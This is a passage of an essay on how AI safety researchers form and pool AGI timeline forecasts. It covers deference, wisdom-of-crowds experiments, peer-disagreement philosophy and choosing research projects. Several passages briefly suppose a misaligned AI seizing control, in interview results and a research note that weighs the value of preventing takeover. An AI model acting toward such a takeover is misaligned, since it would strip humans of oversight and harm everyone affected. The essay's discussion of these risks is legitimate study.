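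But his friends seem to have been a good source. The same 2016 document suggested that a few general AI methods might lead to rapid progress on a very wide range of tasks, which one reader in 2025 called "pretty prescient". If Karnofsky had ignored these advisers to avoid possible bias from friendship, he would also have lost good information.

A critic of AI safety grantmaking has raised a similar worry that friendships between grantmakers and applicants may bias funding decisions. The critic said that the main funders lacked formal safeguards, such as written scoring rules, that might catch this bias.

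Some AI safety researchers think people in their field defer too much to a few leaders. The research organisation FAR AI published *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2024, based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Four of the experts said that many people in the movement don't think enough for themselves. Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of its intellectual leaders, and Ole Jorgensen thought that lots of people were probably deferring without realising it. Jamie Bernardi noted that AI safety had become a major voice in policy, which makes it more worrying if everyone relies on the same few people.

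The interviewer chose people partly for their seniority and range of opinions, and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI was available, though several respondents criticised it. The other 13 didn't necessarily disagree with the four, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics. The four made their complaint when asked about the movement's mistakes, so people had no particular reason to mention that colleagues did think for themselves.

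The same interviews revealed more disagreement than the interviewer had expected. Seven people thought the first human-level AI would be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The interviewer had looked for varied opinions, so these numbers don't measure how varied the whole field was, but the interviews do show that well-known people could express minority views, often under their own names.

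Dissent can still be unpleasant. During the Mechanize dispute, Barnett's defence of himself fell to a negative score on the EA Forum. One reader who didn't find it at all persuasive asked others to stop voting it down because it deserved a hearing, and another who disagreed with Barnett called the "traitor" remark unreasonable. In a separate discussion of timelines, a commenter said it could be hard to argue with people who expect AGI within a couple of years, because they may also expect to die. Doubters might keep quiet out of kindness, so those people would hear fewer objections.

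### The scare of 2017

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel recalled that a few years earlier there had been a strong feeling among effective altruists concerned with the long-term future that short timelines were more likely than not. He remembered people wondering whether newcomers should still start doctorates in machine learning, since AGI might arrive before they graduated. Views had since moved towards later dates and more gradual progress.

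He doubted that evidence explained the whole shift. Little had happened to support longer timelines except that AGI still hadn't arrived, and people could have published many of the arguments for gradual progress a decade earlier. He thought there had been too much deference, but warned that his memory might be exaggerated.

One colleague remembered things differently. He thought most people he knew had kept their 2017 views and new people with other views had joined them. The only remark he recalled about doctorates was a joke by Demis Hassabis, but Shah had heard the worry and guessed it was more common in the San Francisco Bay Area than in Europe. The colleague did remember people around 2016 and 2017 interpreting cryptic comments they had heard third-hand. At one point there was a buzz that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", though it wasn't clear which people or how short.

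The philosopher William MacAskill called this period the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" in a comment on the EA Forum copy of Yudkowsky's post. He said it began when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. DeepMind's Go-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero had also alarmed people, so the scare was a reaction to real progress as well as to other people's views.

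Toby Ord then supplied data from 2017, when he had asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability distributions for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. If the five-year claim had become the dominant view, most of the medians should have been around 2022, but only one was close. However, five of the eight fell between 2032 and 2035. The staff couldn't copy one another's answers on the day, but they worked at the same institute and could have settled on the mid-2030s over months of conversation.

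### Attention

Dramatic forecasts can also get more attention than careful ones. Daniel Kokotajlo has said that when his team was choosing the title of *AI 2027*, he liked "What 2027 Looks Like" and for a while argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but discussions persuaded him that the title should be short and include the number 27. By publication, his and Eli Lifland's median estimates for AGI were both later than 2027, so anyone who remembered only the title would have thought they expected AGI sooner than they did.

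Yudkowsky thought the title "AI 2027" sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. He hadn't complained at the time because he expected a complaint to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had objected. One reader thought the title was a good choice because the alternatives wouldn't have attracted as much attention.

A member of the team said that 2027 was roughly the single most likely year, and that the website had made clear it wasn't a confident prediction. Another participant argued that people who really expect AGI that soon should say so loudly, so that others can prepare and hold them to it later. Both are good defences of the forecasters. But if reporters and readers repeat only the most dramatic forecasts, the public will hear mostly short timelines even if every forecaster is careful.

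One commentator worried that AI companies might treat the scenario as a schedule, much as Moore's law, which predicted steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, became a target for chip makers. Some Anthropic employees gave the commentator reasons not to worry. If the employees were wrong, the scenario would help produce the progress that later seemed to confirm it.

### Social pressure or shared evidence

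Timelines may also converge because everyone is watching the same technology improve. In April 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, published an essay called *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. She recalled that saying human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century used to be a bold claim. By 2025, some company leaders expected it within a few years, and well-known sceptics were replying that it might take a decade or so, which people now called a "long" timeline.

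The sceptics are useful evidence because they have little reason to please their opponents. The AI Impacts surveys also reached many researchers outside the AI safety community, and the median estimate of when machines will be able to do every task has moved earlier in each round since 2022. Social pressure within that community can't easily explain this shift. Publicity might explain some of it, because ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and was the biggest news story in the field as well as a technical result.

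To separate the two explanations, a survey team could randomly assign half of a group to give their timelines under their own names and the other half to give them anonymously. Both halves have seen the same progress, so evidence alone should produce similar answers. If the named answers were closer together, or closer to the date the respondents' employers prefer, concern for reputation would probably be the reason. But this test would miss pressure that has already changed what people sincerely believe.

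Another approach is to look for estimates that change without new evidence. Researchers could record their estimates every month and note what had happened in between. A shift just after a surprising test result is easy to justify, but one that follows a famous person's gloomy post with few new arguments is more suspicious. So is Garfinkel's drift towards longer timelines, if he remembered it correctly. Some delayed shifts are still reasonable, because people can take months to work out what an old result means.

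Probability theory also limits how much a consistent person's estimates should move on average. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that, averaged over many questions, the sum of her squared changes in probability should equal the fall in her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). Suppose a group's probability of AGI by 2037 rises from 40% to 60% during a scare and then falls back to 40%. The squared changes add up to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, but the group's uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 both before and after. This can happen once by chance, when good evidence points one way and then the other. If it keeps happening on many questions, the group is overreacting, though the calculation can't show whether it is overreacting to gossip or to misread test results.

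The most useful record for studying hiring would be each person's estimate before and after joining an organisation. If new staff already had short timelines when they applied, selection explains the agreement among staff. If their timelines shorten after they arrive, their colleagues may have influenced them. New staff at an AI company may also have seen unreleased models, so it would help to compare those who have access to them with those who don't.

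## How far to move towards other people's estimates

A researcher who finds that her colleagues expect AGI ten years later than she does can keep her own estimate, adopt theirs or choose one in between. The usual argument for moving towards theirs is that the average of several people's estimates tends to be more accurate than one person's. But averaging helps only because the estimates differ, and they stop differing if everyone adopts the average.

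### What a spread does for an average

Suppose three people guess the year of an event that happens in 2034.

| Guess | Error in years | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −4 | 16 | 87.1 |
| 2038 | 4 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 2050 | 16 | 256 | 113.8 |
| Average of the column: 2039.3 | 5.3 | 96 | 67.6 |

The average guess is 5.3 years late, so its squared error is 28.4. This equals the average of the three people's squared errors (96) minus the variance of their guesses (67.6).

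The same relation holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) take this "diversity prediction theorem" from a 2007 book by Scott Page. The proof starts from the fact that each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance from the group's average. When you square this sum and average it over everyone, the cross terms cancel, because the distances above and below the average add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the group's squared error plus the variance.

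A variance can't be negative, so the squared error of the average estimate is never larger than the average squared error of the individual estimates. The average estimate can still be less accurate than most of the individual ones, as in the example above, where two of the three people were off by only four years.

The theorem is an identity, so it holds for good and bad groups alike and gives no reason to want more spread for its own sake. If the third person had said 2062, the variance would have risen from 67.6 to 184.9, but the average squared error would have risen from 96 to 272, and the group's squared error would have tripled. Added spread helps only if it raises the variance by more than it raises the average squared error. If two people both say 2038 and another two say 2030 and 2038, each person is four years out, but the second pair's average is exactly right because their errors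 lie on opposite sides of the truth.

The theorem also works for probabilities if an event counts as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't. Rohin Shah's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% and Buck Shlegeris's is 50%, so the midpoint is 27.5%. If there is no catastrophe, the average of their squared errors will be 0.126 and the midpoint's squared error will be 0.076. If there is one, the figures will be 0.576 and 0.526. The midpoint's squared error is about 0.05 lower than their average in both cases. But one of the two men will still be closer than the midpoint, Shah if there is no catastrophe and Shlegeris if there is. So the midpoint is a poor choice for someone who can tell which of them to trust.

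### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

Lorenz and colleagues tested how seeing one another's answers affects a group's estimates. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for each answer close to the truth. Between answers, the students saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and nothing about the others' answers on the remaining two.

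When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much less spread out, but the error of the group's average didn't fall significantly. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer counting outward from the middle answer had to include roughly one more person on each side to reach the truth than in groups that saw no one else's answers. The students became more confident as well.

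The word "undermine" in the title is too strong for these results. By the theorem, if the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, people's own errors must have fallen. A reanalysis by Farrell (2011), *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, found that people's own estimates did become more accurate, while the group's average got no worse. The harm is to an outside observer, who sees twelve similar, confident answers and mistakes their similarity for accuracy. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in their reply to Farrell, wrote of "a collective tunnel vision", which describes the narrowed range well.

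A larger experiment got a more favourable result. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, recruited 1,360 people online to guess quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar, and paid them for accuracy. They placed 1,040 of them in networks of 40 and left the rest to revise their answers alone. In half of the networks, everyone had four contacts. In the other half, one randomly chosen person was connected to the other 39, who saw only that person's answers. People in the networks guessed once alone, then twice more after seeing their contacts' average.

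In the networks with equal connections, the spread fell by 43% and people's own errors fell by 23%. The error of the group's average fell by about 10%, and it fell in 12 of the 13 networks. People who revised alone barely changed their answers.

The group's average improved because people who were further from the truth revised their estimates more than people who were close to it, even when both were equally far from their contacts' average. This gave the more accurate people more influence on the final average, though nobody knew who they were. If everyone had had equal influence, the average would have stayed where it started.

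In the networks built around one person, whether the group became more accurate depended on that person's first guess. The group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32 (in standard deviations of the first guesses) when that guess was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and rose from 0.84 to 1.01 when it was on the other side. Choosing a central person with a good record would hardly have helped, because accuracy on one kind of question barely predicted accuracy on another.

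Becker and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards their contacts' average. More than 80% of revisions landed between the person's own answer and that average. Those people moved 37% of the way on average in the first revision and 26% of the remaining way in the second. Most people gave their own answer more weight than each contact's. Someone who thought her four contacts were each as accurate as she was should have moved 80% of the way at once, which gives all five answers equal weight. With a single contact, she should have moved halfway.

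The two experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, people's answers became more alike and more accurate, and the average answer of groups whose members were equally connected got no worse. They differ on whether that average improved. In a doctoral thesis, Becker (2018) used data from earlier experiments to argue that the Zurich study was too small to detect an improvement.

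The distribution of the first guesses also matters. On the murder question, a few enormous guesses pulled the Zurich students' plain average up to 838, though half the students guessed 170 or less and the truth was 198. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including the two discussed here. Groups did better with unequal influence among members when the first guesses had a long tail, and with equal influence when they didn't. This is because equal influence lets a few wild guesses distort the average, while a randomly chosen leader is unlikely to have made one of them.

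Timeline estimates have a long tail of late dates. When Toby Ord collected median estimates from eight colleagues at Oxford in 2017, the group's median was 2034, but the mean was almost 2041 because two people had said 2054 and 2079. Using the group's median is a simpler way to limit the effect of such answers than giving one person more influence.

The encouraging part of Becker and colleagues' result may not apply to AI. Someone who guesses the number of sweets in a jar may have some sense of how good the guess is. Nobody has had feedback on when AGI arrives, and a forecaster may hold firm because of temperament or reputation. If stubbornness is unrelated to accuracy, discussion won't pull the average towards the truth. The networks built around one person may be a closer comparison, since many people in the 2022 deference survey named the same few forecasters.

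### Averaging dates and averaging distributions

One way to combine several people's timelines is to average the dates at which each person's forecast reaches 10%, 50% and 90% probability. Another is to use a mixture, which averages the probabilities that people give for each date.

| By the end of | Carla | Dev | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| 2029 | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 2032 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
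| 2036 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2050 | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 2070 | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| 2080 | 100% | 90% | 95% |

Averaging their dates gives a median of 2041 and an 80% interval from 2032 to 2058. A mixture of their distributions has a median of 2036 and an 80% interval from 2029 to 2070. The chance that the event comes by the end of 2032 is only 10% with the averaged dates but 27% in the mixture, which allows for the possibility that Carla is right. A person with a five-year project could make a bad decision by using the wrong average.

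The mixture is wider because anyone who adopts it treats disagreement between people as part of their own uncertainty. Its variance is the average of the forecasters' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates. If two people each have a standard deviation of four years, but one centres on 2032 and the other on 2048, the mixture has a variance of 16 + 64 = 80 and a standard deviation of about nine years. The spread between people therefore adds to the group's uncertainty, whereas the diversity prediction theorem subtracts it when calculating the group's error.

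A mixture suits someone who thinks that one of the forecasters has roughly the right picture but can't tell which. It can be too wide when forecasters have separate evidence about the same thing. If one researcher has studied chip supply and another algorithms, someone who understood both arguments might reasonably be more certain than either researcher.

### Whether rational people can go on disagreeing

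In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if three conditions hold. First, they must start with the same prior, which means they would give every claim the same probability if neither had any evidence. Second, each must update correctly on the evidence they see, which may differ between them. Third, their probabilities for the event must be common knowledge, which means each knows the other's number, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

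A researcher's estimate is evidence about what that researcher has seen. If a colleague hears it and keeps a different estimate, and both of them know this, at least one of them is ignoring the other's evidence.

People who reach agreement in this way can end up with an estimate higher or lower than any they started with, rather than splitting the difference. Suppose two people start at 50% for AGI by 2040, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. Both pieces point to "yes", so each person says 70%. When they hear each other's numbers, each can infer that the other also has favourable evidence. The combined odds are 7/3 × 7/3, or 49 to 9, so both should move to about 84%.

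People can also agree on an estimate without using everything they know between them. For example, if two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, both will put the chance that the coins match at 50%, and neither will learn anything from the other's estimate. If they told each other what they had seen, both would know whether the coins match. People who compare timelines should therefore exchange their reasons as well as their numbers.

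AI researchers don't meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. The theorem applies only to people with the same priors, and the two sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration reasoned from different historical patterns, which looks a lot like a difference in priors. The theorem also assumes that each person trusts the other to reason correctly. Someone who suspects her colleague of a mistake can't assume that his estimate accurately reflects his evidence.

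Philosophers have spent more time on this less ideal case, in which someone with the same evidence and equally good judgement (an "epistemic peer") reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, describes two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have done this many times and are equally reliable. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Neither can use her own calculation to show that the other made a mistake, because that calculation is what is in doubt.

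Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives another argument for the same conclusion. Suppose a forecaster counts a colleague as her equal, but whenever they disagree, she thinks she is 70% likely to be the one who is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will believe she was right in about 70 of them and conclude that she is the better forecaster, without having checked any of the answers. To avoid this, Elga argues, she has to give her colleague's view the same weight as her own.

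People who accept this still have to decide where the middle is. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The ordinary average of the two is about 10%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. The sceptics would probably find the second compromise much easier to accept.

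Thomas Kelly rejects the idea that peers who disagree must always move to the midpoint between their views. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), he argues that what a person should believe depends on what the evidence supports. If she has judged the evidence correctly and her colleague hasn't, their beliefs aren't equally justified, even if they seem so to the two of them. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), he accepts that a peer's disagreement is itself evidence and can be a reason to move, but he insists that the original evidence still counts.

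His objection to equal weight is easiest to see when both people are wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, but two researchers misread it and estimate 60% and 80%. If both move to 70%, they have followed the equal-weight rule, but their estimate is still far higher than the evidence supports.

Kelly is right that a compromise can't repair bad reasoning. But his view doesn't much help a researcher who has checked her work, still thinks she is right, and knows that her colleague has done the same. Christensen and Elga tell her what to do, though their advice depends on her judging correctly who her peers are. The friends in the restaurant can judge this from a long record of sums that somebody could check, but nobody has a record of forecasting AGI.

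Elga thinks that in disputes tied to many other questions, such as the morality of abortion, people may not regard each other as peers, because each side thinks the other is wrong about most of the related questions too. The dispute over how fast AI will spread is somewhat like this, since Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan also disagree about self-improvement and what developers learn from real use. But people can too easily use this reasoning to dismiss anyone who disagrees with them about a lot.

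Resolved forecasts are a more neutral test, and those from the 2022 persuasion tournament wouldn't justify either the superforecasters or the experts in ignoring the other group. If a researcher can estimate her own accuracy and a colleague's from a record like this, and their errors are independent, she should weight each person's estimate in inverse proportion to the square of their typical error. If his errors are usually twice as large as hers, she would move a fifth of the way towards his estimate.

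### Ord's argument for broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord concludes from the lasting disagreement among experts that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, instead of having short or long timelines. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that the equally smart and informed people who disagree with her are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly than she is. Between peers, Ord points out, the other person sees more clearly half the time. Many of the people who disagree with her also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is well placed to judge.

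He adds that many of the experts have broad distributions themselves. Kokotajlo, who is known for short timelines, gives a 10% chance to dates after 2050. Someone who adopts only Kokotajlo's median is therefore more certain than Kokotajlo is.

Ord thinks people with a broad distribution have to take both early and late dates seriously, and can't use uncertainty as a licence to believe whatever they like. He compares a minister who picks a comfortable date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

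This is close to the equal-weight view combined with a mixture, and it has the same weak points. How wide the range should be depends on who counts as a peer. Ord's argument also works best if the experts' views are largely independent, but many of them have been reading one another's work for years. The Zurich students' answers converged until the truth was often near the edge of their range or outside it. If the same has happened to AI forecasters, a distribution that covers only the dates they give may still be too narrow.

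Someone who has found an argument that other people haven't considered may be right to keep a narrower range of estimates than Ord recommends. But she should first explain the argument to several people who disagree with her. If they understand it and still don't change their estimates, that is some evidence that the argument is weaker than she thinks.

### If everyone follows the advice

If every researcher adopts a mixture of the same experts' views, they will all hold the same distribution. At first, this costs the pooled estimate nothing. When the three people who guessed 2030, 2038 and 2050 all move to their average of 2039.3, the average doesn't change, and their average squared error falls from 96 to 28.4. (The gain comes entirely from the person who said 2050. The other two get slightly worse.)

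The harm comes later, when people learn something new. Suppose fifty researchers all say AGI will come in 2040. Each publishes the average of her own impression and the other 49 people's latest published dates. Then each separately finds evidence that persuades her that AGI will come in 2030. Each now publishes (2030 + 49 × 2040) / 50, which is 2039.8, so the published dates move by only about ten weeks even though everyone's own impression has moved by ten years.

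In the next round, the dates move to 2039.6. They take 35 rounds to get halfway to 2030. If people rounded to the nearest year, they would all keep publishing 2040 forever. But if they had published their own impressions, everyone could have seen after one round that the whole field had moved.

A common proposal for avoiding this is to separate a researcher's beliefs, her reports and her working hypothesis, which people usually treat as one. She believes the pooled view, so she uses it when she takes out a mortgage or advises a minister. She reports her independent impression to colleagues, labelled as such, because that is the estimate that adds to what they know. Her working hypothesis can differ from both. If her own impression is 2031 and her pooled median is 2037, she can publish both dates and work on methods for monitoring today's language models, on the hypothesis that AGI will be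 built in much the same way.

Philosophers have developed similar ideas for their own field, where peers disagree about almost everything. Zach Barnett (2019), in *Philosophy Without Belief*, suggests that philosophers can sincerely defend the view they reach when they set aside others' disagreement, even if they don't believe it all things considered. Will Fleisher (2018), in *Rational Endorsement*, argues that inquiry benefits from committed advocates, and that a researcher can rationally commit to a theory for the purposes of research without believing it.

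Someone who agrees with Kelly has less need for this separation, because if she has judged the evidence correctly, she may keep her own conclusion or stay close to it. But she would still help her colleagues by telling them which parts of her view came from them.

The separation is hard in practice, because a researcher who has read everyone else's forecasts can't easily work out what she would have thought without them. In the experiments, participants gave a first answer before seeing anyone else's, and Ord collected answers the same way at Oxford. A research group could do this before every discussion of timelines, and it would take only a few minutes. Other people's numbers in that meeting wouldn't influence the first answers, though what people had read before still could.

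A working hypothesis can also turn into a belief. Someone who has worked for five years on the assumption that AGI is near has probably read a lot about fast progress, made friends who expect it, and staked her reputation on it. She may still call it a hypothesis, but her savings and her advice to students will show whether she now treats it as a fact. She can guard against this by writing down the pooled estimate every few months and checking whether it has moved towards the hypothesis without new evidence.

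Some people may also find it hard to work on something they don't believe in, though the difficulty probably depends on the odds. Shlegeris wanted people to pursue factored cognition at odds of 30% to 50%, and company founders often accept worse odds. Probably few people would spend a decade on a hypothesis they considered 2% likely, unless the reward for being right were enormous.

The proposal also depends on researchers continuing to form independent impressions, which takes a lot of work. A researcher who spends three months studying AI progress and then adopts the pooled view ends up with nearly the same belief as a colleague who adopted it on the first day. Her three months of work mostly benefit other people, who can use the impression she reports. If employers and funders reward only accurate final forecasts, copying the average will be the easiest way to satisfy them, and fewer people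 will do the independent work that makes the average accurate.

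## Choosing a research area: own beliefs or the field's average

A researcher choosing what to work on must decide whether to use her independent impression of AI timelines or a pooled estimate. The pooled estimate is usually the better guide to when AI will arrive. But the value of her work also depends on other things, and if everyone uses the same estimate, they may all choose the same project.

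### The calculation for one researcher

The usual method starts with a few scenarios for when AI arrives. For each one, she multiplies its probability by the leverage her project would have there and by her personal fit, meaning how much she would achieve on the project compared with a typical researcher. Then she adds up the results:

expected value = sum over scenarios of (probability × leverage × personal fit).

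Suppose Emma is choosing between fixing faults in today's AI systems and helping to start a new research field. The leverage columns show the value of one year of a typical researcher's work on a made-up scale.

| AI arrives | Emma's own probability | Pooled probability | Leverage of fixing faults | Leverage of starting a field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 40% | 15% | 10 | 0 |
| 2031–2040 | 40% | 45% | 4 | 5 |
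| After 2040, or never | 20% | 40% | 1 | 6 |

If Emma would be typical at both jobs, fixing faults scores higher using her own probabilities, by 5.8 to 3.2, but starting a field scores higher using the pooled ones, by 4.65 to 3.7.

Personal fit can make this difference irrelevant. If Emma is twice as good as a typical researcher at fixing faults, fixing faults scores higher on both sets of probabilities, by 11.6 to 3.2 on her own and 7.4 to 4.65 on the pooled ones. In this example, she needs to decide whose probabilities to trust only if she is less than about 1.3 times as good at fixing faults as at starting a field, and less than about 1.8 times as good the other way round.

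Even if a researcher uses the pooled probabilities, her own judgement deserves more weight in the rest of the calculation, because she probably knows more than her colleagues about her skills and how her project would work.

### Slow projects and the chance of being late

Ord uses a simple version of this calculation in *Broad Timelines* to argue that there may still be time to write books about AI risk. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, he thought transformative AI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

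A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, getting a publishing deal, writing, waiting for publication and at least a year to find readers. Ord thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. If the book is worthless if transformative AI arrives first and keeps its full value otherwise, its expected value is 80% of what it would be without a deadline. By the same reasoning, a twelve-year project keeps about half its value, because Ord's median estimate is 2038.

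The 80% is somewhat generous, because a book that starts to influence people a month before transformative AI arrives counts as on time but won't achieve much. Still, a project can often lose a fifth or even a third of its value and remain a person's best option, because, as Ord points out, the best option is often several times better than the second best.

Ord then makes a correction in the other direction. AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, so direct work on them now is worth more, and in some cases this matters more than the risk of being late. Suppose a book would be worth 100 and a quick project 60. The risk of being late lowers the book's value to 80, which is still higher than the project's. But if neglect makes the quick project worth 1.5 times as much, its value rises to 90 and it becomes the better choice. Ord guesses that if someone's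 best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain their best option about half the time after they take timelines into account.

### Whether most people should aim at short timelines

In a comment on the essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. Such automation may come before Ord's transformative AI, so Greenblatt's 50% and Ord's 20% aren't directly comparable.

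Greenblatt also argued that work has more leverage if AI comes soon, because fewer people are working on the problem now and it's easier to design a solution for a world that has changed little. He thinks short timelines are also more dangerous, and that most work does more good in more dangerous worlds. He expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI comes later, but work aimed at long timelines to be less useful if AI comes early.

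His conclusion can hold even for someone who gives early AI a fairly low probability. Suppose a project aimed at early AI is worth 1 if AI comes early and 0.6 if it comes late, while a project aimed at late AI is worth 0.2 if AI comes early and 1 if it comes late. The first project is better if the chance of early AI is above one third. If both projects are worth twice as much when AI comes early, the threshold falls to 20%, which is Ord's probability for the next five years. So the disagreement depends at least as much on how much more valuable work is when AI comes early, and how much value a project keeps when its timing is wrong, as it does on dates. Nobody has measured either of the first two.

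One reader doubted that work justified by short timelines does little harm if AI comes later. This reader said companies such as Anthropic argue that AGI may come soon, so they should be at the frontier to make it safe, and that these companies then push the frontier forward. Another reader replied that Greenblatt's advice wasn't meant for company employees. The first pointed out that people who fund or support these companies also make decisions based on such arguments.

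TsviBT, an essayist who wishes he had said he was deferring to Yudkowsky, argues that people should also do work that would help if AGI comes in 20 or 50 years. He thinks AGI is not very likely to come very soon, because making it may require new ideas about intelligence that extra computing power can't replace. He also thinks that if it comes within five years, nobody will have solved alignment and everyone will die. In his view, many people couldn't do anything useful in five years anyway, and he would rather they worked on something slower than worried about AGI coming that soon.

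TsviBT and Greenblatt both think short timelines are more dangerous, but they draw opposite conclusions about where work does the most good. Either can be right, depending on how great the danger is. If a year of work reduces the odds of catastrophe by a tenth, a 10% risk falls to about 9.1%, and a 50% risk falls to about 47.4%, a reduction almost three times as large. A 95% risk falls only to about 94.5%. In this simple model, work helps most when the risk is around 50% and does little when catastrophe is almost certain.

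Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives a more detailed comparison, though its authors call it a rough research note. They consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They calculate the value of work to prevent an AI takeover by multiplying the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover.

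Two of the authors estimated how good the future would be if a takeover were prevented. They multiplied the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and then avoiding serious mistakes in how people develop and combine those values. One author's figures for 2027 were 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21, compared with 0.27 for 2035. The other's results were 0.044 and 0.068. Both therefore think preventing a takeover is more valuable in 2035, by 29% and 54%, so it matters little for choosing a scenario that their estimates of how good the future will be differ by a factor of about four or five.

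So a researcher who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035 would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced people who can start now will manage this. Funders may do better to aim at about 2035, because it's hard to spend a lot of money well in a year or two. For work that would improve the future if there is no takeover, the note tentatively favours longer timelines, partly because humanity is more likely to survive to benefit. Greenblatt said he had most sympathy with this kind of objection to his view.

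The note deliberately leaves out how likely each scenario is, so readers must supply the probabilities themselves. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is four times as likely as the 2027 one would need to reduce the risk by five or six points in 2027 to match a one-point reduction in 2035. The authors also warn that if they had used a slightly different model, or made the estimates on another day, they could easily have concluded that the future is best on short timelines.

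### Dividing a field between two methods

Emma's calculation treats leverage as fixed, but a project's leverage usually falls as more people join it. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) worked out what this means for a whole field. He imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all use X-rays, because everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed that way. But only model-building can reveal the structure, so they still haven't found it.

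In one version of the model, the chance that a method succeeds with n workers is

p × (1 − e^(−kn)).

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k is how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances. With N chemists in total, the best number to assign to the stronger method is

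(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building, and k is 0.1. If all 100 use X-rays, the community has a 50% chance of success. The formula gives a best split of about 53 on X-rays and 47 on model-building, which raises the chance to 79.5%. Moving 47 chemists to model-building barely reduces the chance that X-rays succeed, because 53 people are enough to bring that chance close to its 50% maximum.

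The model-builders can treat their method as a working hypothesis without believing it is more likely to succeed than X-rays. Kitcher points out that this makes sense only because they belong to a community. A chemist working alone who wanted the best chance of an answer should use X-rays.

Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no available force could move continents, but a few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks this was better for geology than if everyone had given up on the theory, even if du Toit's choice was unreasonable by ordinary standards.

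### How credit can spread people out

In most fields nobody assigns scientists to methods, but Kitcher showed that ambition can help spread them across methods. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be that person. If all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. One who switches to model-building has only a 2.9% chance of finding the structure, but no one else is using her method, so her chance of the prize is almost six times as high.

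Chemists keep switching until none of them can gain by it, which happens at a 63 to 37 split with these numbers. The community then has a 79.2% chance of success, very close to the best possible 79.5%, even though each chemist was thinking only about the prize.

The result can fail if a method needs a critical mass of workers. In another version of Kitcher's model, progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and then levels off. If each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, the first chemist to switch has only about a 0.1% chance of success, so she should stay with X-rays, and so should everyone else. But if six people switch together, each has about a 0.52% chance of the prize, slightly more than if they had stayed. Kitcher concluded that laboratory directors who can take a team with them may make a field more flexible.

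This matters for slow work in AI safety, because a new research field may need a group, an organisation or a funder to get started, even when everyone involved can see that it's neglected. A researcher may correctly judge that she would achieve little there alone, yet underestimate what six people could do.

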